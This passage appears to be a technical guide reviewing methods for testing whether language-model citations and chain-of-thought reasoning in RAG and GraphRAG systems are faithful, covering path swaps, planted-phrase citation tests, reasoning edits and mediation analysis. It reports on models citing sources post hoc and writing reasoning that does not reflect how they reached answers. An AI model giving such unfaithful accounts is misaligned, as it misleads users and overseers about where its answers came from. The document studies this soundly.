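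Counting can't be the whole explanation, because deleting nearly all the triples left OpenBookQA scores intact as well. Raman and colleagues also replaced the graph encoder's output with zeros, and the models still scored 64.8 and 66.4 per cent, more than half the way from the no-graph score to the full-graph score. Part of the benefit may have come from training with a graph rather than from reading one when answering.

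A language model with triples in its prompt reads the names of entities and relations as words. It doesn't need candidate answers, and it can copy "yen" from a triple into its answer. The swap experiments show that models often do this. So Raman and colleagues' results are a good reason to distrust the paths that a graph encoder highlights, but only weak evidence about GraphRAG.

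## Testing the facts an answer cites

Swapping or deleting the supplied path tests the path as a whole, but a user usually sees only two or three facts that the model cites beside its answer. Asked which currency Zagreb uses, a model might reply "the euro" and cite (Zagreb, capital of, Croatia) and (Croatia, currency, euro). It makes sense to start with the easiest test, which is whether each cited fact exists, then test whether the facts together support the answer, and finally whether the model used them.

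To check that a cited triple exists, a program should look for it in the prompt as well as in the graph. A triple that isn't in the prompt, like those Canedo's models occasionally produced, may be true and may even be in the graph. But the model wrote it from memory, so the triple isn't evidence that the answer came from what the system supplied.

A reader who finds a claim in a cited source tends to assume that the model found it there too. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if it is correct and the document also had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, someone asks for the capital of Germany. A citation of a document that names Berlin as the capital is correct, but it is a post-hoc rationalisation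 if the model answered from memory, as in the Paris example. If the model cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is incorrect.

### Checking written steps against a graph

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, automated the checks for existence and support. They gave the models no triples. The models answered from parametric knowledge, and the researchers used Freebase only to mark the written steps. The procedure goes like this:

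1. Show the model five worked examples, so that it writes numbered steps with one fact in each and then an answer.
2. For each step, find the ten triples in the graph that are closest to it in meaning, using a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. Rescore these ten with (similarity + subject match + object match) ÷ 3, where the matches measure how much of the subject's and object's names appear in the step. Keep the best one.
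3. If the best triple for any step scores below 0.7, record a factual error.
4. Check that each triple starts where the previous one ended. If it doesn't, the chain is incoherent.
5. Check that the chain ends at the correct answer.

Nguyen and colleagues call a chain that passes "faithful", by which they mean that it is grounded and leads to the right answer.

One of their examples shows why checking that each cited fact exists isn't enough. The question asks for the currency of the country that used the Brazilian cruzado. The model wrote that the cruzado was Brazil's currency from 1986 to 1989, then that Brazil is the country where people used the cruzado, and then answered "Brazilian real". Both steps are true and the answer is right, but both steps match the same triple, and neither states the one fact that would support the answer, (Brazil, currency, Brazilian real).

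Before this "generative" test, the researchers ran a "discriminative" one, in which the model sees a question, the correct answer and a path, and only has to judge whether the path is a valid way to the answer. Some paths are valid. The others have random entities swapped in, have the right triples in the wrong order, or come from a different question. ChatGPT scored 89.9 per cent without examples in its prompt, and the researchers conclude that models have the knowledge to reason well, which is too generous for some of the models. The score averages over the valid paths and the three invalid kinds, so a model that always answered "no" would get 75 per cent. Llama 2 70B scored 78.0 per cent but accepted only 18.8 per cent of the valid paths.

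The generative test gave the result that people usually cite. On Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), a set of mostly two-hop questions, six models' answers scored an average of 15.76 points higher than their reasoning. On GrailQA, another Freebase benchmark, the gap was 16.44 points. The average gaps are similar, but the underlying results are quite different. ChatGPT scored 49.9 for answers and 37.1 for reasoning on CWQ, so most of its right answers came with a chain that passed. On GrailQA it scored 23.7 and 4.2, so most of its right answers came without one.

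Some of the gap comes from errors in the program's marking. Two doctoral students checked 100 of ChatGPT's chains on CWQ by hand, and the program had rejected about 16 per cent of the chains they accepted. By a rough calculation, correcting for this would shrink ChatGPT's gap on CWQ from about 13 points to 7 or 8. The program also searched only the parts of Freebase that the benchmarks' reference queries return, so it could mark a true fact as an error if no query needed it. In another published example, a model wrote that Helen Keller died in Connecticut. The graph gives her place of death as Easton, which is a town in Connecticut, but the match scored 0.57 and the program marked both the step and the answer wrong.

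Nguyen and colleagues also report that the gap grows with model size. This roughly holds on GrailQA, but on CWQ, ChatGPT's gap was slightly smaller than that of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Newer models

These models date from 2023. Later studies mostly check reasoning against text instead of a graph, and they still find right answers alongside wrong steps. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found this using human annotators, for six models on three sets of multi-hop questions. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026) reports the same for Search-R1, a model trained to search for documents before it answers, based on a human check of 500 samples from each of three datasets. Error-free reasoning also became rarer as questions needed more steps. The clearest figure comes from *GRACE: Step-Level Benchmark for Faithful Reasoning over Context* (2026), which is not the graph benchmark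 of the same name. It found that 49.5 per cent of reasoning traces with at least one step that the supplied text didn't support still reached the right answer. In some of these the model had filled a gap from memory, and in others it had corrected an earlier mistake.

A trace with wrong steps and a right answer may still be an accurate account of how the model got that answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps which steps in a long trace serve as premises for later ones. In that analysis, 79.6 per cent of the wrong steps didn't connect to the final answer, often because the model had tried an approach and dropped it. Counting wrong steps would make an accurate trace that includes such dead ends look worse than a tidy post-hoc rationalisation.

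Difficulty also distorts the comparison. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), traces with at least one false fact led to a right answer 32.2 per cent of the time on a benchmark called EntityQuestions, compared with 71.1 per cent for traces without one. On SimpleQA-Verified the figures were 26.4 and 41.4 per cent. These gaps don't by themselves show that false facts in the reasoning cause false answers, because hard questions produce more of both. Among traces for the same question, those with false facts still led to a right answer less often, but the fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, where a slope of 1 through the origin would mean no difference.

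For systems that search a graph, the closest recent measurement comes from Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*. They score each answer by its source: 1 if a graph query produced it, 0.5 if the model chose from memory among candidates the graph produced, and 0 if the model answered from memory alone. The average is the knowledge-grounded rate. Think-on-Graph, the system in which the model directs the search, had a rate of 30.3 per cent on CWQ with the newer GPT-4.1-mini. Graph queries alone therefore produced at most 30 per cent of the answers, and at least 39 per cent had no graph evidence behind them. The answers still scored an F1 of 41.2, only 6 points more than the same model got from chain-of-thought prompting without a graph.

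Sun and colleagues' estimate of the share of answers that came from memory alone was about half the new figure, but they counted only correct answers and used older models. The new figure also comes from the developers of a competing system, which scored 69.1 per cent on the same test.

Their paper gives a good example of a path that leaves part of a question unsupported. The question asks which American directors have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar. A search can find the directors in the graph but leave their nationality to the model's memory. If the model wrongly identifies Tom Hooper as American, the answer is wrong even though every step in the displayed path, from the Oscar to the actor to Hooper, is true.

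Liu, Zhou and Wang also multiply the knowledge-grounded rate by F1 to get a single score, Faithful-F1. A system that is right mainly when it uses the graph can get the same score as one that is right mainly when it doesn't, and readers would most want to know which is which. Reporting accuracy separately for answers that use the graph and answers that don't would be better.

### Planting words to move a citation

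None of these checks shows whether the model used a fact it cites. Wallat and colleagues proposed a test based on the expectation that adding irrelevant text to the prompt should not change what the model cites if the answer stays the same.

The researchers tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered questions that people had typed into a search engine, using five passages from Wikipedia for each. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited a passage for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. They then ran the model again and recorded whether it cited the altered passage for that phrase. It did in 57 per cent of cases when the altered passage was a retrieved one that the model hadn't cited before, 55 per cent when the model had cited the passage for something else,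 and 12 per cent when the passage was picked at random.

The paper's summary describes this as "up to 57% of the citations" lacking faithfulness, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The 57 per cent is a share of only those doctored prompts for which the phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened in 63 to 70 per cent of runs. Command R+ can also cite several passages for one phrase, so a new citation doesn't necessarily replace the old one.

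Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with tighter controls and a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took the four consecutive words with the most letters from each cited sentence, appended them to a passage that the sentence hadn't cited, and ran the same prompt again. The prompt requires exactly one citation per sentence, so the model can't cite the altered passage for a sentence without dropping the original citation.

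In their main example, the researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from the article about him. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman television episode and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, even though passage 1 was still in the prompt.

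The number of such cases means little without knowing how often the model would have cited that passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract a matched control:

attributable rate = P(model cites the doctored passage | words planted) − P(model cites it | words not planted)

For uncited passages, the control rate has to be zero. Removing the four words restores the original prompt exactly, and the model, set to pick its most likely word every time, then repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage. The results on four sets of questions were:

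| Dataset | Cited sentences tested | Citation moved | Control | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 371 | 52 | 0 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 319 | 29 | 0 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 433 | 64 | 0 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | 864 | 25 | 0 | 2.9% |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan summarise their results as about one citation in seven, but the pooled figure is 145 out of 1,123, or about one in eight. The rate is much lower on RAGTruth, which uses ordinary web pages and has longer answers, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the lower rate. Either way, a figure from one dataset shouldn't be quoted as a property of the model.

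The control subtracted nothing, so it can't explain why these rates are so far below 57 per cent. The two studies differ in model, citation format, length of the planted phrase and method of counting. Khan and Bhuyan included every test sentence, whether or not the planted words reappeared, because those words reappeared in 60 to 74 per cent of answers even when nobody had planted them.

In another variant, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and counted whether the new answer cited that passage anywhere. It did so in 79 to 90 per cent of cases. In the control, without the planted words, the rate was 100 per cent, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model was already citing. Planting the words therefore lowered the rate by 10 to 21 points, so the high rate on its own is not evidence of post-hoc rationalisation.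 Under a stricter count, in which the model had to cite the passage for the particular sentence that the words came from, the rate attributable to the planted words was between 10.6 and 19.7 per cent. Only RAGTruth, where the rate was 10.6 per cent, had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

They also tested whether training a model to answer correctly makes it cite more faithfully. Three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, were trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the original model by between −1.6 and +4.3 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. R-Search did slightly worse than the original model on all four datasets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth, where its rate was 5.9 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent for the original.

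That is about what one would expect when the rewards don't depend on the citations. The study could reliably detect changes of about 7 points, so it doesn't rule out a small improvement. It also gave the agents five fixed passages instead of letting them search as they normally do. Under these conditions, Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52 per cent of the QAMPARI questions, so its rate there covers only the questions it answered.

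### Does a moved citation prove that the original was unfaithful?

If four added words change what an answer cites, the citation is poor evidence of where the answer came from. For three reasons, though, this doesn't show that the original citation was unfaithful.

The doctored passage does contain the planted words. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passages, and after the change passage 4 links Heath Ledger to a role in a text about the Joker. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing it could count as following instructions, but they haven't checked by hand how many of their cases fit this explanation. It is less convincing when the planted words make no sense in context. The program chose them by counting letters, so only some will make sense.

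The test also compares two runs, and the model may have taken Ledger's name from passage 1 in the original run and from passage 4 in the second. In that case, both citations were faithful. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, and confirming this would require looking at the model's internal states.

Finally, a model may choose its answer and its citation by partly separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by copying internal states from a run with a relevant document into a run with an irrelevant one, and vice versa. They found that the decision to cite relied heavily on whether the same entity appeared in both the document and the question. When they strengthened the components involved, the model added over 90 per cent of the citations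 it had left out, with hardly any effect on whether its answers were correct. If the model in the Ledger example works like this, it could have read the answer in passage 1 but attached the citation by matching names, so the original citation would point to the right source for a bad reason. But van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they haven't shown that the two processes are separate.

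A citation that doesn't move when a phrase is planted is weak evidence of faithfulness too. Almost any current model can name the actor who played the Joker without the passages. It could answer from memory, then read all five passages and cite the Ledger article because it supports the answer. A planted phrase would not move this citation, but the citation would still be unfaithful. The attributable rate therefore measures how easily matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. This is useful to know, but it sets neither a minimum nor a maximum on the share of unfaithful citations.

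A more direct test is to apply the answer swap from the previous section to the cited source. In the Ledger example, this means replacing his name in passage 1 with another actor's, making sure no other passage gives the answer, and seeing which name the model writes. Wallat and colleagues list reacting to such a change as another condition for faithful citations, but did not test it. This test also compares two runs, and a model that notices the conflict may behave differently because of it.

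The planting test can also be adapted to triples. For the Zagreb question, a developer could add (Andorra, currency, euro) to the prompt and see whether the model cites it in place of (Croatia, currency, euro). The added triple is true and contains the answer, but doesn't support it. This avoids the first objection, because citing a fact about Andorra can't be explained as following instructions.

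### Necessary, sufficient and complete citations

An answer usually cites more than one fact, and a test of single citations can't show whether the set as a whole accounts for the answer. Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, split this into three properties, each with its own deletion test:

- The citations are necessary if the answer fails when the cited facts are gone.
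- They are sufficient if the answer survives when only the cited facts are left.
- They are complete if the answer survives the removal of everything the model looked at but didn't cite.

A set of citations can have one of these properties without the others. If the graph states Croatia's currency in two places, citing either one may be sufficient but isn't necessary.

They tested an agent, a language model that explores a graph by calling search tools until it is ready to answer. They built a graph of 1,815 entities from the Wikipedia passages for 30 multi-hop questions. Then they set aside five questions that the model could answer without the graph, which removed most of the problem of parametric knowledge. On average, the agent visited about 12 entities per question and cited about 2. That difference alone isn't a sign of bad citations, since search tools return many entities that turn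 out to be useless.

For each question they altered the graph according to what the agent had visited and cited, and ran a fresh agent on it. They did the same for two stricter agents. One had to submit its evidence for validation before it could answer ("evidence first"), and the other could cite only entities that it had visited ("visited only"). The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

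| Graph given to the new agent | Plain agent | Evidence first | Visited only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76 | 80 | 72 |
| Cited entities removed | 36 | 32 | 40 |
| As much removed at random | 84 | 76 | 80 |
| Only cited entities kept | 68 | 28 | 24 |
| Visited but uncited entities removed | 68 | 68 | 60 |

These results rest on 25 questions, so each question is worth 4 percentage points. Removing the cited entities cut the plain agent's accuracy from 76 to 36 per cent, a loss of ten correct answers, while removing entities at random caused no comparable drop. This is reasonable evidence that the cited entities mattered. But the agent still got nine questions right without them, and the model had not been able to answer any of those nine from memory, so the graph must often have contained another route to the answer.

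The evidence on sufficiency and completeness is much weaker. With only the cited entities left, the plain agent's accuracy dropped from 76 to 68 per cent, a difference of two questions. Random removal raised it by the same amount, so changes this small may be chance, although Terrenzi and colleagues suggest that random removal may reduce noise. Removing the visited but uncited entities also lowered the plain agent's accuracy by two questions. All three agents got worse under this last test, so uncited facts may play some part, but the agents all answered the same 25 questions, so their results are not independent. The paper also describes the random control sometimes as removing entities and sometimes as removing pieces of text, which makes it hard to tell how well it matches the other deletions.

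The two stricter agents did far worse than the plain one when only their cited entities were left, at 28 and 24 per cent. This is the largest surprise, because their rules were supposed to produce better citations. The rules may have led them to cite too little, or a strict agent may have trouble finishing its routine in a graph with only two entities, whatever those entities are. The test can't separate these explanations, because a new agent has to search again from the start. A cleaner test of sufficiency would put the cited facts straight into a prompt and ask for the answer.

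### Explanations made by deletion

In the studies so far, the model wrote the citations and the researchers tested them. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the explanation from deletion tests, without using the model's own account. This is appealing because the explanation shows which deletions changed the answer, so the model has no chance to rationalise.

Their system answers multiple-choice medical questions. A language model first extracts a graph of about 53,000 entities from medical articles. For each question, the system finds the entities in the question, takes the shortest path between them in the graph, and turns that path into text for the prompt. After the model answers, the system runs it again with a node (one entity), an edge (one relation) or a sub-path (usually a whole triple) removed from the path. It counts how often removing each piece changes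 the answer, and tells the user which piece had the biggest effect.

Removing a sub-path had the strongest effect in 57 of 128 cases on one set of medical questions and in 23 of 37 on another. This is unsurprising, since removing a sub-path deletes more text than removing a node or an edge. The method needs about 20 model calls per question, while an older method that deletes five tokens of the retrieved text at a time needed over 60.

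The paper's worked example shows how such an explanation can mislead. The question describes a baby whose missing kidneys led to too little amniotic fluid, which left the lungs underdeveloped. It asks whether to classify this as an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The path ran from the lung condition through "persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn" to the lack of fluid, and the system chose "an association". When Balanos and colleagues removed the hypertension node, the answer changed to "a sequence". It also changed when they removed the relation between the hypertension and the lack of fluid. The explanation given to the user is therefore that persistent pulmonary hypertension was the most important condition for answering the question.

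But "a sequence" is the right answer, because doctors call this condition the Potter sequence. The hypertension node was important only because it seems to have led the model to a wrong answer. A user who reads that it was the most important condition will probably take that as a reason to believe the answer.

Developers should also be cautious about this example because removing the relation alone changed the answer, but removing the whole triple that contains it did not. A sentence with a gap may disrupt the model's processing more than a missing sentence does. Or the original and new answers may have been almost equally likely, so that any small change could have switched them. The controls from the previous section, rerunning the unaltered prompt and deleting something unrelated, would help to distinguish these possibilities. This kind of explanation would also be more useful if it included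 the new answer, as in "without this entity, the system answers 'a sequence'", because a doctor could then check that answer.

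## Editing the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes

Researchers edit the chain of thought and leave the prompt unchanged to test whether the answer depends on what the model wrote. Deleting facts from the prompt only shows whether the answer depends on what the system supplied. A model given (Croatia, currency, euro) in its prompt may select "the euro" at once and then write two sentences about Zagreb and Croatia that have no effect on the answer.

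A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes part of its input. A researcher can therefore stop the model before it answers, edit its reasoning, and let it continue as if it had written the edited version itself.

### Four edits

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four edits that later studies still use. They tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they sampled 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences. Suppose the model had answered the Zagreb question with "Zagreb is the capital of Croatia. Croatia uses the euro. So the answer is the euro." The edits would look like this:

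- **Early answering.** Keep only "Zagreb is the capital of Croatia" and ask for the answer. If the model already says "the euro", it didn't need the other sentences.
- **Adding a mistake.** Change the second sentence to "Croatia uses the kuna", let the model write the rest from there, and then ask for the answer.
- **Paraphrasing.** Have another model reword the sentences without seeing the question. If accuracy drops, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader can't see.
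- **Filler.** Replace the whole chain with rows of dots. If the dots help as much as the reasoning did, the benefit came from the extra computation the model does over a longer text, and the words were beside the point.

Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, and replacing it with dots brought no improvement over answering directly. So this model's gains came from the content of what it wrote. The result for dots may not hold for later models, since this one had probably seen little such text in training.

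### From a curve to a score

Early answering produces a curve for each task. Lanham and colleagues cut every chain after each sentence in turn and counted how often the model gave the same answer as it did with the full chain. The figures below are invented, for two tasks with four-sentence chains:

| Sentences kept | Simple facts: same answer | Algebra: same answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 30% |
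| 1 | 92% | 40% |
| 2 | 96% | 50% |
| 3 | 98% | 80% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

The score is the area over the curve, the part of the graph above the line. A higher score means that answers depended more on the text. For algebra, the distances from 100 per cent are 70, 60, 50, 20 and 0. Averaging each neighbouring pair gives 65, 55, 35 and 10, whose mean is about 41, so the score is 0.41. The same calculation for simple facts gives 0.05. When chains differ in length, the task's score is the average of the scores for each length, weighted by how common that length is. If 60 per cent of the algebra chains have four sentences and score 0.41, and the rest have three sentences and score 0.31, the task's score is 0.6 × 0.41 + 0.4 × 0.31 = 0.37.

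Lanham and colleagues computed this score for early answering and for added mistakes:

| Task | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | Early-answering score | Added-mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
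| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning changed more than 60 per cent of the answers on AQuA and fewer than 10 per cent on each of the three science tasks. On HellaSwag, reasoning made the model less accurate, yet its answers depended on the reasoning more than they did on four tasks where reasoning improved accuracy.

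On every task, adding mistakes to the written reasoning changed answers more than cutting text from it did. Similarly, swapping a triple in the supplied path was more informative than deleting it.

A low score is a sign of post-hoc rationalisation, but doesn't prove it. After reading "Zagreb is the capital of Croatia", a model may internally take the step that the deleted sentence described, in which case the full chain described its reasoning accurately. A high score shows that the text influenced the answer, but there may be other influences that the text doesn't mention.

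### Separating the question from the reasoning

When an answer survives an edit to the written reasoning, the model may have worked it out again from the question. Mediation analysis can measure this by splitting a cause's effect on an outcome into a direct part and a part that passes through something in between, the mediator. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) applied it to twelve language models, with the question as the cause, the written reasoning as the mediator and the answer as the outcome.

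The method needs a pair of questions, each with its own reasoning:

- X₀ is the Zagreb question, and R₀ is the reasoning that leads to the euro.
- X₁ is the same question about Budapest, and R₁ is the reasoning that leads to the forint.

Y₀₁ then stands for the answer the model gives to question 0 when the text that follows it is reasoning 1, and so on for the other combinations. With Acc for the share of answers that are right for the original question,

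direct effect of the question = Acc(Y₀₀) − Acc(Y₁₀)

indirect effect through the reasoning = Acc(Y₀₀) − Acc(Y₀₁)

If the model is given the Zagreb question with the Budapest reasoning and answers "the forint", it has relied on the reasoning, which raises the indirect effect. If it is given the Budapest question with the Zagreb reasoning and still answers "the forint", it has relied on the question, which raises the direct effect. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right with matching reasoning, 50 after the reasoning changes and 80 after the question changes. The indirect effect is 40 points and the direct effect is 10.

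Paul and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the altered questions, for instance by changing "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to a question about Neptune. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, the indirect effect was 40.0 points for GPT-4 and 15.3 for ChatGPT. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it was 21.0 for GPT-4 and 56.3 for ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored lower on GSM8K because it was better at maths. When Paul and colleagues read the outputs, they found that GPT-4 treated the pasted steps as wrong and then wrote correct ones.

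The formula also caps the indirect effect at Acc(Y₀₀). In the maths results, Llama 3 70B's indirect effect fell from 66.9 points on two-step problems to 37.5 on six-step problems. Paul and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning is less faithful. But if the model also got fewer of the longer problems right to begin with, the lower cap would explain some of the fall.

### Training a model to use its own steps

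The same paper describes a training method, FRODO, which uses two small models. One learns to write correct reasoning and the other learns to answer from it. The answering model sees each question twice, and training lowers two losses together:

−log P(right answer | question, correct reasoning)

−log P(other answer | question, altered reasoning)

The question is the same whether the reasoning is correct or altered, so the model can't do well by memorising one answer per question and has to read the steps. A further term widens the gap between the right answer's score with correct reasoning and its score with altered reasoning.

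For a model with 3 billion parameters, the indirect effect on StrategyQA rose to 39.9 points, compared with 32.2 after ordinary training on written reasoning. On QuaRel, a set of questions about how quantities relate, it rose from 29.2 to 31.2. Without the loss for altered reasoning, the StrategyQA figure was 34.6, so most of the gain there came from that loss. On all four benchmarks, the accuracy of a 770-million-parameter model was also between 4.7 and 5.7 points higher than after ordinary training.

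Paul and colleagues tested the model on the same kind of altered reasoning it was trained on, so the increase in how much its answers depend on the written reasoning may be smaller elsewhere. A model that follows its steps more closely will also follow bad ones, just as one that follows its graph more closely will repeat the graph's errors.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, pursue a similar aim without altered examples. They add a training stage that rewards chains of thought for making the model's own output easier to predict. In their tests, this made the chains more relevant to the final answer, including in models whose reasoning had not been deliberately degraded. But a chain can predict an answer without having produced it, so models trained this way still need the same editing tests as any others.

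### Adding a supplied path

GraphRAG has one more route to the answer than the systems in these studies. The model can take it from its weights, from the supplied path or from its own written steps, and in normal use all of these point to the euro. A developer can separate them by making them disagree:

1. Choose a question that the model answers correctly from memory, so that its weights point to the euro.
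2. Change the currency in the supplied path to the yen.
3. Start the model's reasoning with a sentence that gives the currency as the peso, and ask for the answer.

An answer of "the peso" means the model followed the written step, "the yen" means it used the supplied path, and "the euro" means it answered from memory. Such a three-way conflict is unusual, and a model may detect it and behave differently than usual, so running each change separately is also useful. The matched controls are the same as in the tests on supplied paths.

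### Checking that the steps and the answer agree

Reasoning can imply the right answer without having led the model to it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) handles this with a stricter score for models that write a structured intermediate result, from which a fixed rule gives the answer. A chain of triples is a good example, because a program can follow it. Let m be the structure that the model writes, C(m) the answer that the rule derives from it, and y the answer that the model gives. An asterisk marks the versions after an edit. Then

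self-consistency = share of cases where C(m) = y

strong faithfulness = share of cases where C(m) = y and C(m\*) = y\*

A model that writes (Croatia, currency, euro) and answers "the euro" is self-consistent. If the researcher changes "euro" in the triple to "kuna", the rule gives "the kuna", and the model passes the stricter test only if it gives the same answer. This is probably the most convenient test in this section for a developer whose system makes the model write out a path, because a program can do all the scoring.

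Most models reason in ordinary prose, which no simple rule can evaluate. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) therefore uses a language model to read each part of the output and decide which answer that part favours (its "stance"). This judge agreed well with human annotators (an F1 of 0.952). The study tested twelve open-weight reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer, on 7,186 problems in seven areas. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote plausible but flawed reasoning that leads to a particular wrong answer. The researchers put this text at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue.

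To count as faithful on a problem, a model has to meet two conditions:

- **Stance consistency.** In both the normal run and the edited one, the reasoning and the answer favour the same option, or the text identifies the specific step that made it change course.
- **Causal influence.** After the insertion, either the model's further reasoning or its answer favours a different option from before.

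Han and colleagues scored only the cases in which the inserted reasoning disagreed with the model's original reasoning, about 73 per cent of the total. Models failed 49.7 per cent of these. Pass rates ranged from 26.1 per cent for Magistral-Small to 73.3 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Models did worst on code (24.2 per cent) and maths (28.1 per cent) and best on legal questions (70.2 per cent).

Most failures came from inconsistency in the edited run; inconsistency in the normal run was comparatively rare. A typical example is a silent correction, where the model continues from a flawed step and reaches the right answer without mentioning the flaw. So the 49.7 per cent describes how models behave when someone tampers with their reasoning, and is not an estimate of how many everyday answers have unfaithful reasoning.

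The definition also penalises a response that most readers would want. Suppose the inserted text ends with "so Croatia uses the kuna". The model writes "That is out of date. Croatia adopted the euro in 2023" and answers "the euro". The response passes on consistency because the model identified the error. But its further reasoning and answer are the same as in the normal run, so the inserted text had no causal influence and the case counts as unfaithful. Failures of influence were less common than failures of consistency, so this doesn't overturn the overall result, but a developer should look at silent and open corrections separately.

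Two of their comparisons are useful for choosing a model. In two model families, versions that had gone through reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning scored lower than versions with the fine-tuning alone (46.3 against 60.1 per cent for MiMo-7B, and 50.9 against 61.4 for Olmo-3-7B). Han and colleagues suggest that the rewards cover the format and the final answer but not whether the reasoning leads to that answer. Larger models did not reliably score higher. The score fell from the smaller to the larger gpt-oss model, but rose from 42.0 to 73.3 per cent between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. That increase is partly an artefact, because the smaller Qwen model often left its reasoning empty on one of the seven tasks. By a rough calculation, it would score about 49 per cent without that task.

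These tests require editing the reasoning a model writes, which providers of commercial models often block. Han and colleagues instead pasted the flawed reasoning into the conversation, but the models frequently treated it as the user's writing. A developer who builds on a closed model may therefore be able to edit only the reasoning path supplied in the prompt.

### Why an edit can mislead

The most obvious problem is that the model may repair the inserted error, as GPT-4's maths results and the silent corrections show. A model that keeps its answer after the edit may have ignored its reasoning, or may have read it carefully enough to catch the error. To tell these apart, the tester has to read or classify what the model wrote after the edit. The tester can also reduce visible repair by asking for the answer without further steps, although the model may still correct the error internally.

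Edited text also differs from the model's own. Lanham and colleagues estimate that at least 80 per cent of the mistakes they inserted were plausible, so up to a fifth may not have been. The mediation results suggest that the source of the text can matter even when the text is fluent. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT's indirect effect was 15.3 points with its own reasoning but 2.6 with GPT-4's. On maths problems the effects were similar, at 56.3 and 57.8. So a model may rely less on another model's reasoning on some tasks, and a test that uses such text would then underestimate how much the model relies on its own.

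Replacing the reasoning with filler is the most unnatural of these edits. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with a single "..." because earlier work had found repeated filler less reliable, and it counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. But the answer can also change because two options were about equally likely to begin with, or because the odd input disrupted the model. As with deleted triples, the rate of change should be compared with the rate in reruns that leave the reasoning intact.

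The third difficulty, which is harder to control, is that a score for unfaithful reasoning may really measure how good the model is at the task, as the title of *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) suggests. Lanham and colleagues' results fit this well. If their eight tasks are ranked by how often the model was right without reasoning, the early-answering scores run in almost exactly the opposite order, with only TruthfulQA out of place. Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. On ARC Easy the model was right 96 per cent of the time both with and without reasoning, so at most 8 per cent of its answers could have changed, whatever it did with its written steps.

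Lanham and colleagues' comparison of model sizes has the same ambiguity. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. They describe this as larger models producing less faithful reasoning, but the reason could equally be that larger models need less help with the tasks. The larger models' answers do depend less on the written reasoning, but that isn't evidence that the reasoning describes their computation less accurately.

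Han and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy and their score after adjusting for model and task (a correlation of 0.09, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.14 to 0.31). This offers only limited reassurance, because adjusting for task removes the differences in difficulty between tasks, which is where the problem appeared in the earlier study. Developers can use the same remedy as in the tests on supplied paths, which is to sort the questions by whether the model gets them right without writing anything first and report the two groups separately.

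### Changing the model and leaving the text alone

One way to avoid unnatural text is to edit the model instead. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Tutek and colleagues (2025) that alters a model's weights to make it unlearn the knowledge behind a step of its reasoning, then checks whether the answer changes. If a model writes that Croatia uses the euro and still answers "the euro" after forgetting this, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. The method's weak point is that the model has to forget the fact thoroughly and keep everything else intact.

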